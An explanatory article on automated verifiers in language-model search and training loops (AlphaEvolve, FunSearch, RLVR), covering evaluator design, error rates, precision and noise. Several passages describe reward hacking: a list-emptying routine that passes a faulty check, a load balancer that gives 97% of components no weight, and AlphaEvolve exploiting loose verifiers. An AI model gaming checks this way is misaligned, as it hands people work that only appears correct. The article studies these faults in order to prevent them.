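# Automated verifiers and what AI can optimise in software and AI systems

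## What an automated verifier does in an optimisation loop

An automated verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution to a task without a person looking at it. Programmers have relied on such procedures for decades, including proof checkers and test suites that run after every change to a program. In the last few years, engineers and researchers have also used them with language models to look for faster code, better scheduling rules, new mathematical constructions and better ways of training AI models. A language model can write thousands of versions of the same piece of code, far more than anyone could read, and the verifier checks and scores them to determine which to keep. Because the selection depends on the verifier, the result can be no more trustworthy than its checks.

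An optimisation loop starts from a baseline, an existing solution that works but could be better. The model proposes a changed version, called a candidate. The verifier checks whether the candidate is correct, and further code measures how good it is, for instance how fast it runs. The verifier and these measurements together make up the evaluator. The loop keeps the better candidates, shows some of them to the model as material for new proposals, and repeats until the budget runs out. Generating many candidates and keeping those that the evaluator scores best is called search.

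### The loop in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system built at Google DeepMind, follows this pattern closely. The user supplies an initial program and an evaluation function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Comments in the program mark the blocks that the system may rewrite. The program must be complete, but it can be crude, with functions that just return a constant. The evaluation function, usually a Python function called `evaluate`, takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, with higher being better. If the task is to find the largest graph with some property, the function runs the candidate to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. For other tasks, it may have to train a machine-learning model before it can return a score.

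One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs that serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, in the form of passages to find in the parent and text to put in their place.
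4. The system applies the edit, which yields a child program, and the evaluator runs the child.
5. A promising child goes into the database with its scores and can become a parent in its turn.

If the database always supplied the single best program as the parent, the search would soon produce only variations on one idea. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older evolutionary methods: island models, which develop separate populations in parallel, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of several kinds. The 2025 version also mixed two language models, a fast one to generate many candidates and a stronger one to provide an occasional better idea. Evaluation can run in stages, starting with small, easy tests and saving those that need more computing for candidates that have done well so far. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on a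 single candidate.

Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a cloud service since July 2026. The service provides the language models, the database and the code that writes the prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the evaluator, because what counts as a good solution depends on the customer's business. The evaluator runs on the customer's machines and sends scores back to the service. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that in one project at Klarna, a payments company, the system went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

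AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced in December 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues paired a language model with an evaluator that guarded against the model's plausible but wrong ideas. They used it on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The prompt contained two earlier programs in order of score, followed by the header of the next version for the model to fill in. FunSearch evolved a single short function to improve a single score, and used about a million samples from the model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files to improve several scores at once, and Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples are enough.

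### The check and the score

An evaluator checks whether a candidate's output is valid and, separately, measures how good it is. FunSearch's evaluator for the cap set problem does both in a few lines of code. A cap set is a collection of points in a certain grid with no three on a line, and mathematicians want large ones. The function first tests whether the program's output is a cap set. If it is, the function returns the number of points. Otherwise it returns nothing, and FunSearch discards the program.

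A sorting routine makes an even plainer example. The specification, the statement of what the program must do, is that the routine returns the items it received, in ascending order. Among correct routines, faster is better. An evaluator for this could look as follows:

```python
def evaluate(candidate):
    for items in test_lists:
        if candidate(items) != sorted(items):
            return None                       # wrong: reject
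    return -median_time(candidate, workload)  # right: rank by speed
```

The loop at the top is the verifier, which compares the candidate's output with that of Python's built-in `sorted`. Here `sorted` is the reference implementation, a trusted program whose outputs define the right answers. The last line computes the score. It times the candidate on a workload, the set of inputs chosen for measurement, and negates the time so that faster candidates score higher.

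Google Cloud's guidance differs on how strictly the correctness check should come before the score. *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness "as a hard gate, not part of the reward function", and calls this the primary defence against candidates that game the metric. *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four tests out of five gets 0.8 and the search can recognise that it is close. A search that starts from broken code needs some sign of progress, but if the share of tests passed is added to speed in a single score, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a failed test. *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a design that avoids most of this problem. It gives partial credit at the testing stage and measures performance only for correct candidates, so a nearly correct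 sorting routine can still become a parent without competing on speed.

### Selecting programs and training models

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the evaluator is used only to select programs. The language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change during the search. The search produces a program that someone can read, test again or throw away.

The same kind of check can also train the model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name for this: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model receives a prompt *x* and writes an answer *y*. A verification function *v* returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct (*Tulu 3* used 10) and zero otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to maximise

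$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a fixed copy from before this training. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the fixed copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

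The verification functions in *Tulu 3* are simple. For school mathematics problems, the function extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with the known solution. For instructions that contain a formal constraint, a function tests whether the reply satisfies it. For code, the usual check is to run unit tests. These checks replace the reward model used in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that a checking program can also return a grade on a scale instead of only a pass or fail.

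In a search, a wrong verdict from the verifier can leave the user with one bad program, which a further test may still catch before anyone deploys it. In training, a wrong verdict changes the model's weights and can make it more inclined to produce that kind of answer later, on other tasks, when the verifier is no longer there. The two uses can also feed into each other. Novikov and colleagues describe distilling AlphaEvolve's improved performance into the next generation of its underlying models as a natural next step.

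### Ways for an evaluator to be wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong candidate (a false accept) or fail a right one (a false reject). Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms for RLVR.

The sorting evaluator above can easily produce false rejects. Suppose the items are customer records to be sorted by date, and the specification allows records with the same date to appear in any order. The reference, Python's `sorted`, keeps such records in their original order. A candidate that swaps two of them still meets the specification, but the verifier rejects it because its output differs from the reference.

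The evaluator can also produce a false accept. Suppose a candidate empties the list it receives and returns that same list. Python evaluates the left side of the comparison first, so the list is already empty when `sorted(items)` runs. Both sides are then empty lists, and the candidate passes. It also runs in almost no time, so it gets an excellent score. Swapping the two sides of the comparison fixes this particular flaw.

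Raising the score in this way, through a fault in the evaluator and without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, but it also applies to searches in which no model learns anything, and it does not imply that the candidate or the model has intentions. One protection is to put the scoring code where the candidate cannot change it. Google's introductory tutorial for AlphaEvolve says this separation lets the search optimise "without gaming the metric". That overstates the protection, because the list-emptying routine leaves the evaluator's code unchanged and alters only the data that the evaluator reads next.

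A candidate can also overfit, which means it does well on the evaluator's inputs but worse on other valid ones. If the workload contains only short lists, the search may settle on a method that is quick for short lists and very slow for long ones. The routine still sorts every list correctly, but its score is a poor guide to how it will perform in use. The standard remedy is to check the winner with a held-out test, using inputs that neither the search nor the model has had access to. This may not expose reward hacking, because the list-emptying routine will pass again if the held-out test repeats the faulty comparison.

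RLVR removes one source of such trouble, because it has no learned reward model to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes verification without being correct. That accounts for false accepts, but a verifier can also reject correct solutions. False accepts are also a large exception, since any weakness in the tests can cause them.

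### Why search makes the faults matter more

An engineer who wrote a sorting routine by hand could use the evaluator above for years without trouble, because nobody who means to sort a list writes a routine that empties it. Ordinary tests are meant to catch the mistakes of people who are trying to do the job, and the engineer's understanding of the job covers much of what the tests leave out.

A search depends far more on the same few lines of verifier code because it runs thousands of candidates through them. Even a fault that an ordinary candidate would almost never trigger gets thousands of chances to appear, and selection then favours the candidates that trigger it. Emptying a list is quicker than sorting it, so a single candidate that did this would rank above every candidate that sorted the list, and a user who took the top result would get a program that doesn't sort. A candidate that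 wrongly passes also becomes a parent, and the next prompt presents it to the model as an example of success.

The language model reduces this risk somewhat because it reads the problem description, so most of its proposals are real attempts at the task, unlike random edits to a program. But the loop still selects candidates only by the evaluator's scores. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) states that "the evolutionary search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure". This is slightly too strong, since a fault that no candidate happens upon does no harm, but the risk grows with every candidate the search tries. An error rate measured on ordinary programs can mislead for the same reason. Cai and colleagues model a verifier with one rate for each kind of error, but such a rate describes a particular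 mix of candidates, and a search keeps shifting the mix towards whatever passes and scores well.

False rejects usually do less harm than false accepts, because the search may find another candidate similar to the one rejected. This doesn't hold when the verifier always rejects a whole family of correct solutions, as the sorting check does with routines that reorder equal dates. The search then avoids that family, and inspecting the winning program won't reveal what the search missed.

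### The limit its developers state

Novikov and colleagues regard automated evaluation as both the key advantage and the main limitation of their method, AlphaEvolve. Running the code filters out the language model's mistakes, so the search can continue for many steps without pursuing plausible but wrong ideas. However, the method only handles problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator. This excludes tasks that need manual experiments, and only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model, called a model judge, to grade qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as a program's simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised the system for this kind of evaluation.

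Their statement concerns tasks for which no evaluator exists. Even when a task does allow one, getting it right can take much longer than the few lines of the sorting example suggest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that guided the system towards valid solutions. They worked out many of the details of what they wanted only after they had started running experiments.

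## Deciding whether a task can be scored automatically

Building an evaluator can take months, so it makes sense to find out early whether the task allows one. In practice, code can usually check some of what matters but not all of it, and someone has to decide whether that part is worth optimising on its own. An engineer can work through the decision in this order:

1. Write down what makes one candidate better than another, and ask whether people who know the field would agree.
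2. Name the procedure that will produce the verdict and the score without a person. If none exists, look for preparatory work that would create one.
3. Mark the code that candidates may change. The smaller and more self-contained it is, the better.
4. Time one evaluation and multiply by the number of candidates the search will need.
5. Find out whether an exact solver, or a rule written by an expert, would do the job more cheaply.
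6. List what the score leaves out, and decide who will look at it before anyone uses the winner.

Google Cloud lists four options for the procedure in step 2 that it says cover almost every real deployment: a formula applied to the candidate's output, a performance test on the target hardware, a simulation with fixed random seeds, and validation on data the candidate has not seen. If none of these produces a number, Google Cloud advises building a simulation or a proxy measure before starting any search.

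### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. The gap varies widely between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

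Wei, an AI researcher, builds a general claim on this, which he calls verifier's law. He holds that training AI on a task becomes easier in proportion to the task's verifiability, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that the task meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
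- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

He reasons that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of signal. A search that leaves the model's weights unchanged benefits in much the same way, because every scored candidate can inform the next prompt. Factoring a very large number shows why the graded reward matters. A computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly and beyond dispute by multiplying, but a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it came, so a search can't tell which guesses to build on.

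Wei's evidence for the law is mostly historical. Nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But as he says, a benchmark that didn't meet the conditions would have struggled to become popular. The record therefore shows rapid progress on checkable tasks but contains few uncheckable ones for comparison. Wei doesn't measure either quantity in the law, so "proportional" is a figure of speech.

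Andrej Karpathy makes a similar claim in *Verifiability*, with three conditions. The environment must let the AI start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. Wei's list does not include the ability to start again, which can determine whether a task on a live system qualifies. After a scheduler has delayed customers' jobs, it cannot rerun the same morning, so candidate schedulers need to be tested in a simulator or on recorded jobs.

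Some measurements suggest that tasks differ in how much easier they are to check than to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well language models solved problems with how well they judged proposed solutions. Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and a standard logic problem called 3SAT stood out as easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve. How easy a task is to check can also depend on whether someone has found a good method. Matrix multiplication is an example, although the paper contrasts it with Sudoku and 3SAT as a task with no such shortcut for the checker. Redoing the multiplication saves no work, but a well-known randomised test, Freivalds' algorithm, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. This takes far less computation than a full product, and repeating the test makes an undetected error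 as unlikely as the user wants.

The objective-truth condition is harder to work around. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows formally that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on a task where people disagree about the right answer. Intuitively, such a verifier always gives the same verdict on a given answer, so when two competent judges disagree about that answer, the verdict must contradict one of them. A team can still choose one judgement and write it into the specification, but the verifier then measures agreement with the team's rule, and people who rejected that rule will still reject some of the answers that score best.

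### Work done beforehand

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at once. Reading someone else's program for errors is tedious, but with tests that have ample coverage, a computer can check any number of programs quickly. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. If the request is "Name a Dutch soccer player", people can check many answers against a list of famous players, but an obscure name would still need research.

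This preparation is especially worthwhile in a search, where a week spent writing tests may let the team check 5,000 programs instead of one. But the tests have to cover what the team cares about, and it is easy to overestimate how much they cover. A layperson can see that photographs load on a website like Instagram, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will survive ten times the traffic. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site is working properly does not account for these problems.

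Even matters of taste can sometimes be scored automatically. Google Cloud suggests generating pairs of outputs, having an expert pick the better one in each pair, and fitting a logistic regression to the choices. The fitted formula then scores every candidate in the same way, without a person in the loop. But it is based only on one expert's choices among the outputs shown, and a search will soon produce outputs unlike those.

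A language model can also write the verifier. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that does this for tasks collected from real use, most of which come without a check. On all four benchmarks tested, its verifiers agreed with the official verdicts better than those from seven simpler set-ups did. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the generated verifiers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. On another benchmark, giving the model background evidence and domain rules without guidance on how to write checks led it to add checks that correct solutions failed. A generated verifier is therefore a useful draft, but someone should test it on known correct solutions before using it in a search.

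### Why performance problems suit automatic scoring

Many problems in computer systems need relatively little of this preparation. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that performance problems in networks, databases and operating systems naturally allow reliable verifiers. An engineer can test whether a new method is faster or cheaper by running the system on representative workloads and comparing the measurements with the baseline. Checking that the system still works is often simple too. For example, a load balancer must schedule every task it receives, and a router must forward every packet. The code that changes is usually short enough for a person to read, and a simulator can often stand in for the real system at low cost. The argument applies widely, since more than a third of the papers in their brief survey of leading conferences had a performance algorithm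 as their main contribution.

Even when a task is simple to check, someone still has to write the check. In later work by the same group, one candidate balanced the load very well by giving 97% of the components no weight, until a rule in the evaluator prevented this.

Cheng and colleagues set three requirements for a suitable problem, and give examples that fail each of them.

The change should be confined to one part of the system. Schedulers, cache managers and load balancers qualify because their decision rules sit in one place. Consensus protocols, which let a group of machines agree on a shared record even when some fail, do not qualify because their behaviour depends on how stored state, network messages and failure detection interact. The language models of 2025 were poor at changes spread across so many parts. Such changes may become less difficult as models improve, but the protocol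 would still be hard to check because a fault may appear only when messages and failures arrive in a rare order.

Evaluation must reliably show which of two solutions performs better and whether they produce the same outputs, and it must be easy to do. This can be impossible for database query plans, the sequences of steps a database follows to answer a request. If a plan can be rewritten in any way, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the new plan is equivalent to the old one. But some changes, such as reordering joins (the steps that combine tables), provably preserve the plan's meaning. Allowing only those changes makes the task checkable but narrows the range of candidate plans.

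Each evaluation must also take little time and compute, since a search may need hundreds or thousands of iterations. Cheng and colleagues give compressing a model's weights as an example of a task that fails this requirement, saying it can take more than 12 hours per evolution cycle. However, the results table in the same paper gives 12 hours for a run of 200 iterations, which is under four minutes each. Their extended version, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), drops the figure and refers to problems that need hours of GPU time. The example is doubtful, but the requirement still matters because training runs of 12 hours or more are common enough.

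### What a thousand evaluations cost

Suppose a search evaluates 1,000 candidates. The time per evaluation then decides whether the result arrives the same afternoon or the year after next:

| Time per evaluation | One at a time | 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6.9 days | 1.7 hours |
| 12 hours | 500 days | 5 days |

Using 100 machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing. The 12-hour evaluations still use 12,000 machine-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour for a machine with one graphics processor, they cost $24,000, while the ten-second evaluations cost less than $6. If each 12-hour evaluation needs eight processors, the cost rises to $192,000. Running evaluations in parallel also weakens the search somewhat, because the scores from a batch of 100 candidates can only be used to improve later batches. The search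 gets ten rounds of improvement instead of the thousand it would get by testing candidates one at a time.

Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to roughly ten minutes or less. The problems in *Let the Barbarians In* were well within that limit, averaging between 36 seconds and about five minutes per iteration. Runs of 100 iterations took one to eight hours and cost at most $30 each, not counting the researchers' time on prompts and evaluators, which was typically a few hours to a few days. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible for AlphaEvolve, but 1,000 candidates would then take 100,000 machine-hours, more computing time than most organisations have.

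Staged evaluation, as used in AlphaEvolve, can make a task practical to score even when each full test takes hours. If a ten-second test discards 95% of 1,000 candidates, the remaining 50 need 600 hours at 12 hours each, so one machine finishes in about 25 days instead of 500. This works only if the short test ranks candidates roughly as the long one would. A training method that learns fast in its first minute may end up worse than one that starts slowly, and the short test would then discard the better method.

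### What feedback from the verifier adds

A reliable verifier that takes few resources to run can guide the next proposals as well as pick the best one. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tried to measure how much this guidance helps. Their task came from numerical simulation, where engineers divide space into cells and replace derivatives with arithmetic on neighbouring cells. A mimetic operator is a replacement that also preserves properties of the original equations, such as conservation. Accurate ones are hard to design because they must combine conservation, stability and accuracy at the boundaries.

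The language model in this experiment never wrote an operator's coefficients. It chose the structure, such as how to treat each boundary and how many neighbouring cells to use. A conventional program then solved for the coefficients, and a separate verifier tested the algebra, the stability properties and the error on sample equations, with the same thresholds for every search method. Over 1,200 solver calls, the verifier accepted these shares of the proposals:

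| How the proposals arose | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, full metrics from earlier programs | 66 of 120 | 55.0% |
| Language model, "illumination" archive | 64 of 120 | 53.3% |
| Expert-informed prior, no language model | 120 of 240 | 50.0% |
| Language model, structure of earlier programs only | 32 of 120 | 26.7% |
| Statistical model trained on earlier results | 57 of 240 | 23.8% |
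| Language model, no archive | 20 of 120 | 16.7% |
| Uniform random search | 32 of 240 | 13.3% |

An illumination archive usually means an archive organised to keep varied solutions, as in MAP-Elites. The language model did not do significantly better than random search when it was given only the structure of earlier programs, but its acceptance rate was twice as high when it was given the full metrics. De Curtò and de Zarzà do not regard the comparison as fully causal, because it used three different models and the schedules that assigned them to roles differed between the conditions.

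The metrics seem to have helped by steering the model towards better kinds of structure, since letting it repair failed proposals made little difference. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired proposals and 25 of 55 fresh ones. Of the 638 programs for which no coefficients existed and the cause was known, 637 broke a condition on the operator as a whole, which a local repair can rarely fix.

The strongest operator came from the structure-only condition, so a high acceptance rate did not guarantee the best single result. That operator's error on the test equation was about 63 times lower than an earlier design's. For someone who needs one excellent program, the best candidate matters more than the average one, and this experiment gives no clear evidence that feedback improves the best candidate.

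The result that most weakens the case for using a language model came from the expert-informed prior, a rule that generates proposals using a specialist's knowledge of which constructions tend to work. It reached 50.0% without a model. At an equal budget of 12 calls, it was also the only method whose best-so-far results were significantly better than those of random search. Where such knowledge exists, the baseline should include it.

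Some tasks can be easy to score but better suited to other tools, such as exact solvers. Cheng and colleagues do not expect language-model search to be as effective on problems that existing solvers can handle directly, such as integer linear programs, which optimise a linear formula over whole numbers under linear constraints. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* likewise rules out linear and convex objectives, as well as problems with few design choices.

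### What each kind of task leaves unchecked

Even in mathematics, where checks are cleanest, a score covers only part of the goal. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find explicit constructions that code could check, but left mathematicians to turn patterns in the tested cases into a general theorem. Checks can also have loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that replaced a condition meant to hold everywhere, such as positivity, with a discrete approximation.

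Product strategy and frontier research are at the other end, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) places them in the hardest category of its model of human effort. People must specify what they want because the work is new, and they must review the results because code can't check them. In this model, better verification reduces the reviewing but not the specifying, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell people what to ask for. The model is a theoretical framework, not a measurement, but it explains why a good test suite helps less with a new product than with a faster version of an old one.

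The times below are rough orders of magnitude for a single check.

| Task class | What code can check | How fast | What is left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions | Whether the object meets the stated conditions, and its size or value | Usually seconds | Whether the pattern holds beyond the tested cases, and whether the result is interesting |
| Compiler rewrites | Equal outputs on test inputs, speed and, for some restricted kinds of code, a proof of equivalence | Seconds for tests, up to hours for proofs | Untested inputs where no proof exists, and the effect on other programs and processors |
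| GPU kernels (short routines for graphics processors) | Outputs close enough to a reference implementation, and running time on the target chip | Seconds to minutes | Untested data sizes, rounding errors that build up over many steps, and speed on other chips |
| Schedulers | Whether every task runs and meets its deadline, and the cost or delay on a recorded workload | Seconds to minutes in a simulator | Workloads unlike the recording, and anything the simulator omits |
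| Model training | Error on held-out data after a run of fixed length | Minutes for a small model, days or weeks for a large one | Whether the gain survives at full scale, and behaviour that no test covers |
| Product features | Functional tests, crashes and response times | Seconds to minutes, or weeks for a trial with users | Whether the feature is worth having, and how hard the code will be to maintain |
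| Research judgement | Whether the code runs and a reported result can be reproduced | Minutes to days, but often years to learn whether the question was a good one | The choice of question and the meaning of the answer |

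## How accurate a verifier must be for the amount of search

How low a verifier's false-accept rate (the share of wrong programs it passes) must be depends on how rare correct candidates are and how many candidates the search tries. Most engineers would be happy with a rate of one in a hundred, because they run the verifier on colleagues' code, most of which is correct. In a search, most candidates may be wrong, so even with a small false-accept rate, most of the accepted programs can be wrong.

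### The share of accepted candidates that are correct

Three numbers determine how far to trust an accepted candidate:

- *p*, the share of all candidates that are correct
- *a*, the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts
- *f*, the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts

Of all candidates, a share *pa* is correct and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. The share of accepted candidates that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

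$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

If 1% of 100,000 candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones will accept 950 of the 1,000 correct candidates and 990 of the 99,000 wrong ones. Only 49% of the candidates it accepts are correct. On a harder task, where 0.1% of candidates are correct, the same verifier accepts 95 correct candidates and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of those it accepts are correct.

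Turning the formula round gives the false-accept rate that a task requires. The table assumes that the verifier still accepts 95% of correct candidates.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Highest false-accept rate for 90% precision | Highest false-accept rate for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 85 | 1 in 940 |
| 1% | 1 in 940 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |

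The false-accept rate has to be well below the share of correct candidates. Removing false rejects raises precision only slightly. If the verifier in the example accepted every correct candidate, precision would rise from 49% to 50%.

A longer search yields more accepted programs, but each is no more likely to be correct, because the number of candidates does not appear in the formula. Running the same tests again doesn't help either, because a program that passed by exploiting a gap in them will pass again. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise precision in the example from 49% to 99%. Two test suites written from the same specification probably miss some of the same bugs, so the real gain would be smaller.

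Precision measures how often an accepted candidate picked at random is correct, but a search picks the accepted candidate with the best score, and a wrong program often scores well because it skips part of the work. If any wrong program that passes would outrank all the correct ones, a single false accept makes the search return a wrong program. With a false-accept rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false accept among *N* wrong candidates is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% for 1,000 wrong candidates and 63% for 10,000. Keeping the risk below 5% over 1,000 wrong candidates takes a rate of about 1 in 20,000, which is too low to establish by testing the verifier on a few hundred wrong programs. It is more practical to assume that a wrong program will get through and to check the winner by other means.

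### Resampling with incomplete tests

Resampling means generating answers until one passes the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much this can improve a weak language model. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites for the same tasks to see which were correct.

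Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger suites. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. Part of the result follows from the precision formula alone, because a weaker model has a lower *p* and so gets lower precision from the same verifier.

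The study also tested scoring that penalised wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that the verifier accepted lost a set number of points, and finding nothing scored zero. With a penalty of four points, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer for the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The limit varied between models, and some could usefully make many more attempts when the penalty was low.

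Programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct, even though each attempt is independent of the others, because easy tasks usually get an accepted program early, which leaves mostly hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. Among programs accepted on the first attempt, 93% are correct. By the fifth attempt, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and only 19% of the programs accepted then are correct. A team that runs the same loop on many tasks therefore has most reason to doubt the programs that took the most attempts to find.

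The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks are short, so the exact numbers of attempts may not carry over to newer models or longer tasks. The ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions, but not to a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs.

### How noise flatters the winner

A verifier returns yes or no, but the score that ranks the accepted candidates usually contains noise. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The programs' scores differ only because of this error, so the search selects the program whose error favours it most.

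If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all *n* of them stay below *z* standard deviations is Φ(*z*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where Φ(*z*) is the chance for a single measurement. This formula gives an average largest error of 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 measurements. With a standard deviation of 2%, the top-scoring candidate therefore appears 3.24 × 2% = 6.5% better than the baseline on average, although no candidate is a real improvement. The average is 3.1% for 10 candidates, 5.0% for 100 and 7.7% for 10,000. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

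Normally the candidates do differ, and part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. If both the true quality and the noise are normal and independent, and the noise averages zero, then

$$\text{expected true lead} = \text{measured lead} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

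where the lead is the distance from the average candidate. If true quality varies by 1% and the noise is 2%, only a fifth of the measured lead is real. The best of 1,000 candidates appears 7.2% better than average and is in fact 1.4% better. Cutting the noise to 0.5% lowers the apparent lead to 3.6% but doubles the real one to 2.9%, because the search now picks a better program. Noise thus affects the quality of the winner as well as the honesty of the reported number.

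The remedy is to re-measure the finalists on fresh data. Measuring all 1,000 candidates 25 times would take 25,000 runs, but measuring only the top 20 that often takes 500 and cuts the noise on each from 2% to 0.4%. The team can then pick the best of the 20 and measure it once more for the figure it reports, since picking the best of 20 also inflates the result, by about 0.7% if they are equally good. The new measurements must vary whatever caused the noise. If a program scored well because it was given an easy random workload, timing it again on the same workload removes timing noise but doesn't correct for the easy workload. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the best program from each run on a scheduling task because the evaluator drew only one random workload per evaluation.

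### Over-optimising a learned reward

In the formula above, expected true quality always rises with the measured score, but by a smaller amount. When a neural network provides the score, true quality can start to fall while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this for reward models, the networks that predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

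They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and original models. When the optimisation consists of keeping the best of *n* answers, this divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

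Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it, with separate values for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That sixtyfold increase raises *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from the original, although it also needs more distance to reach its peak.

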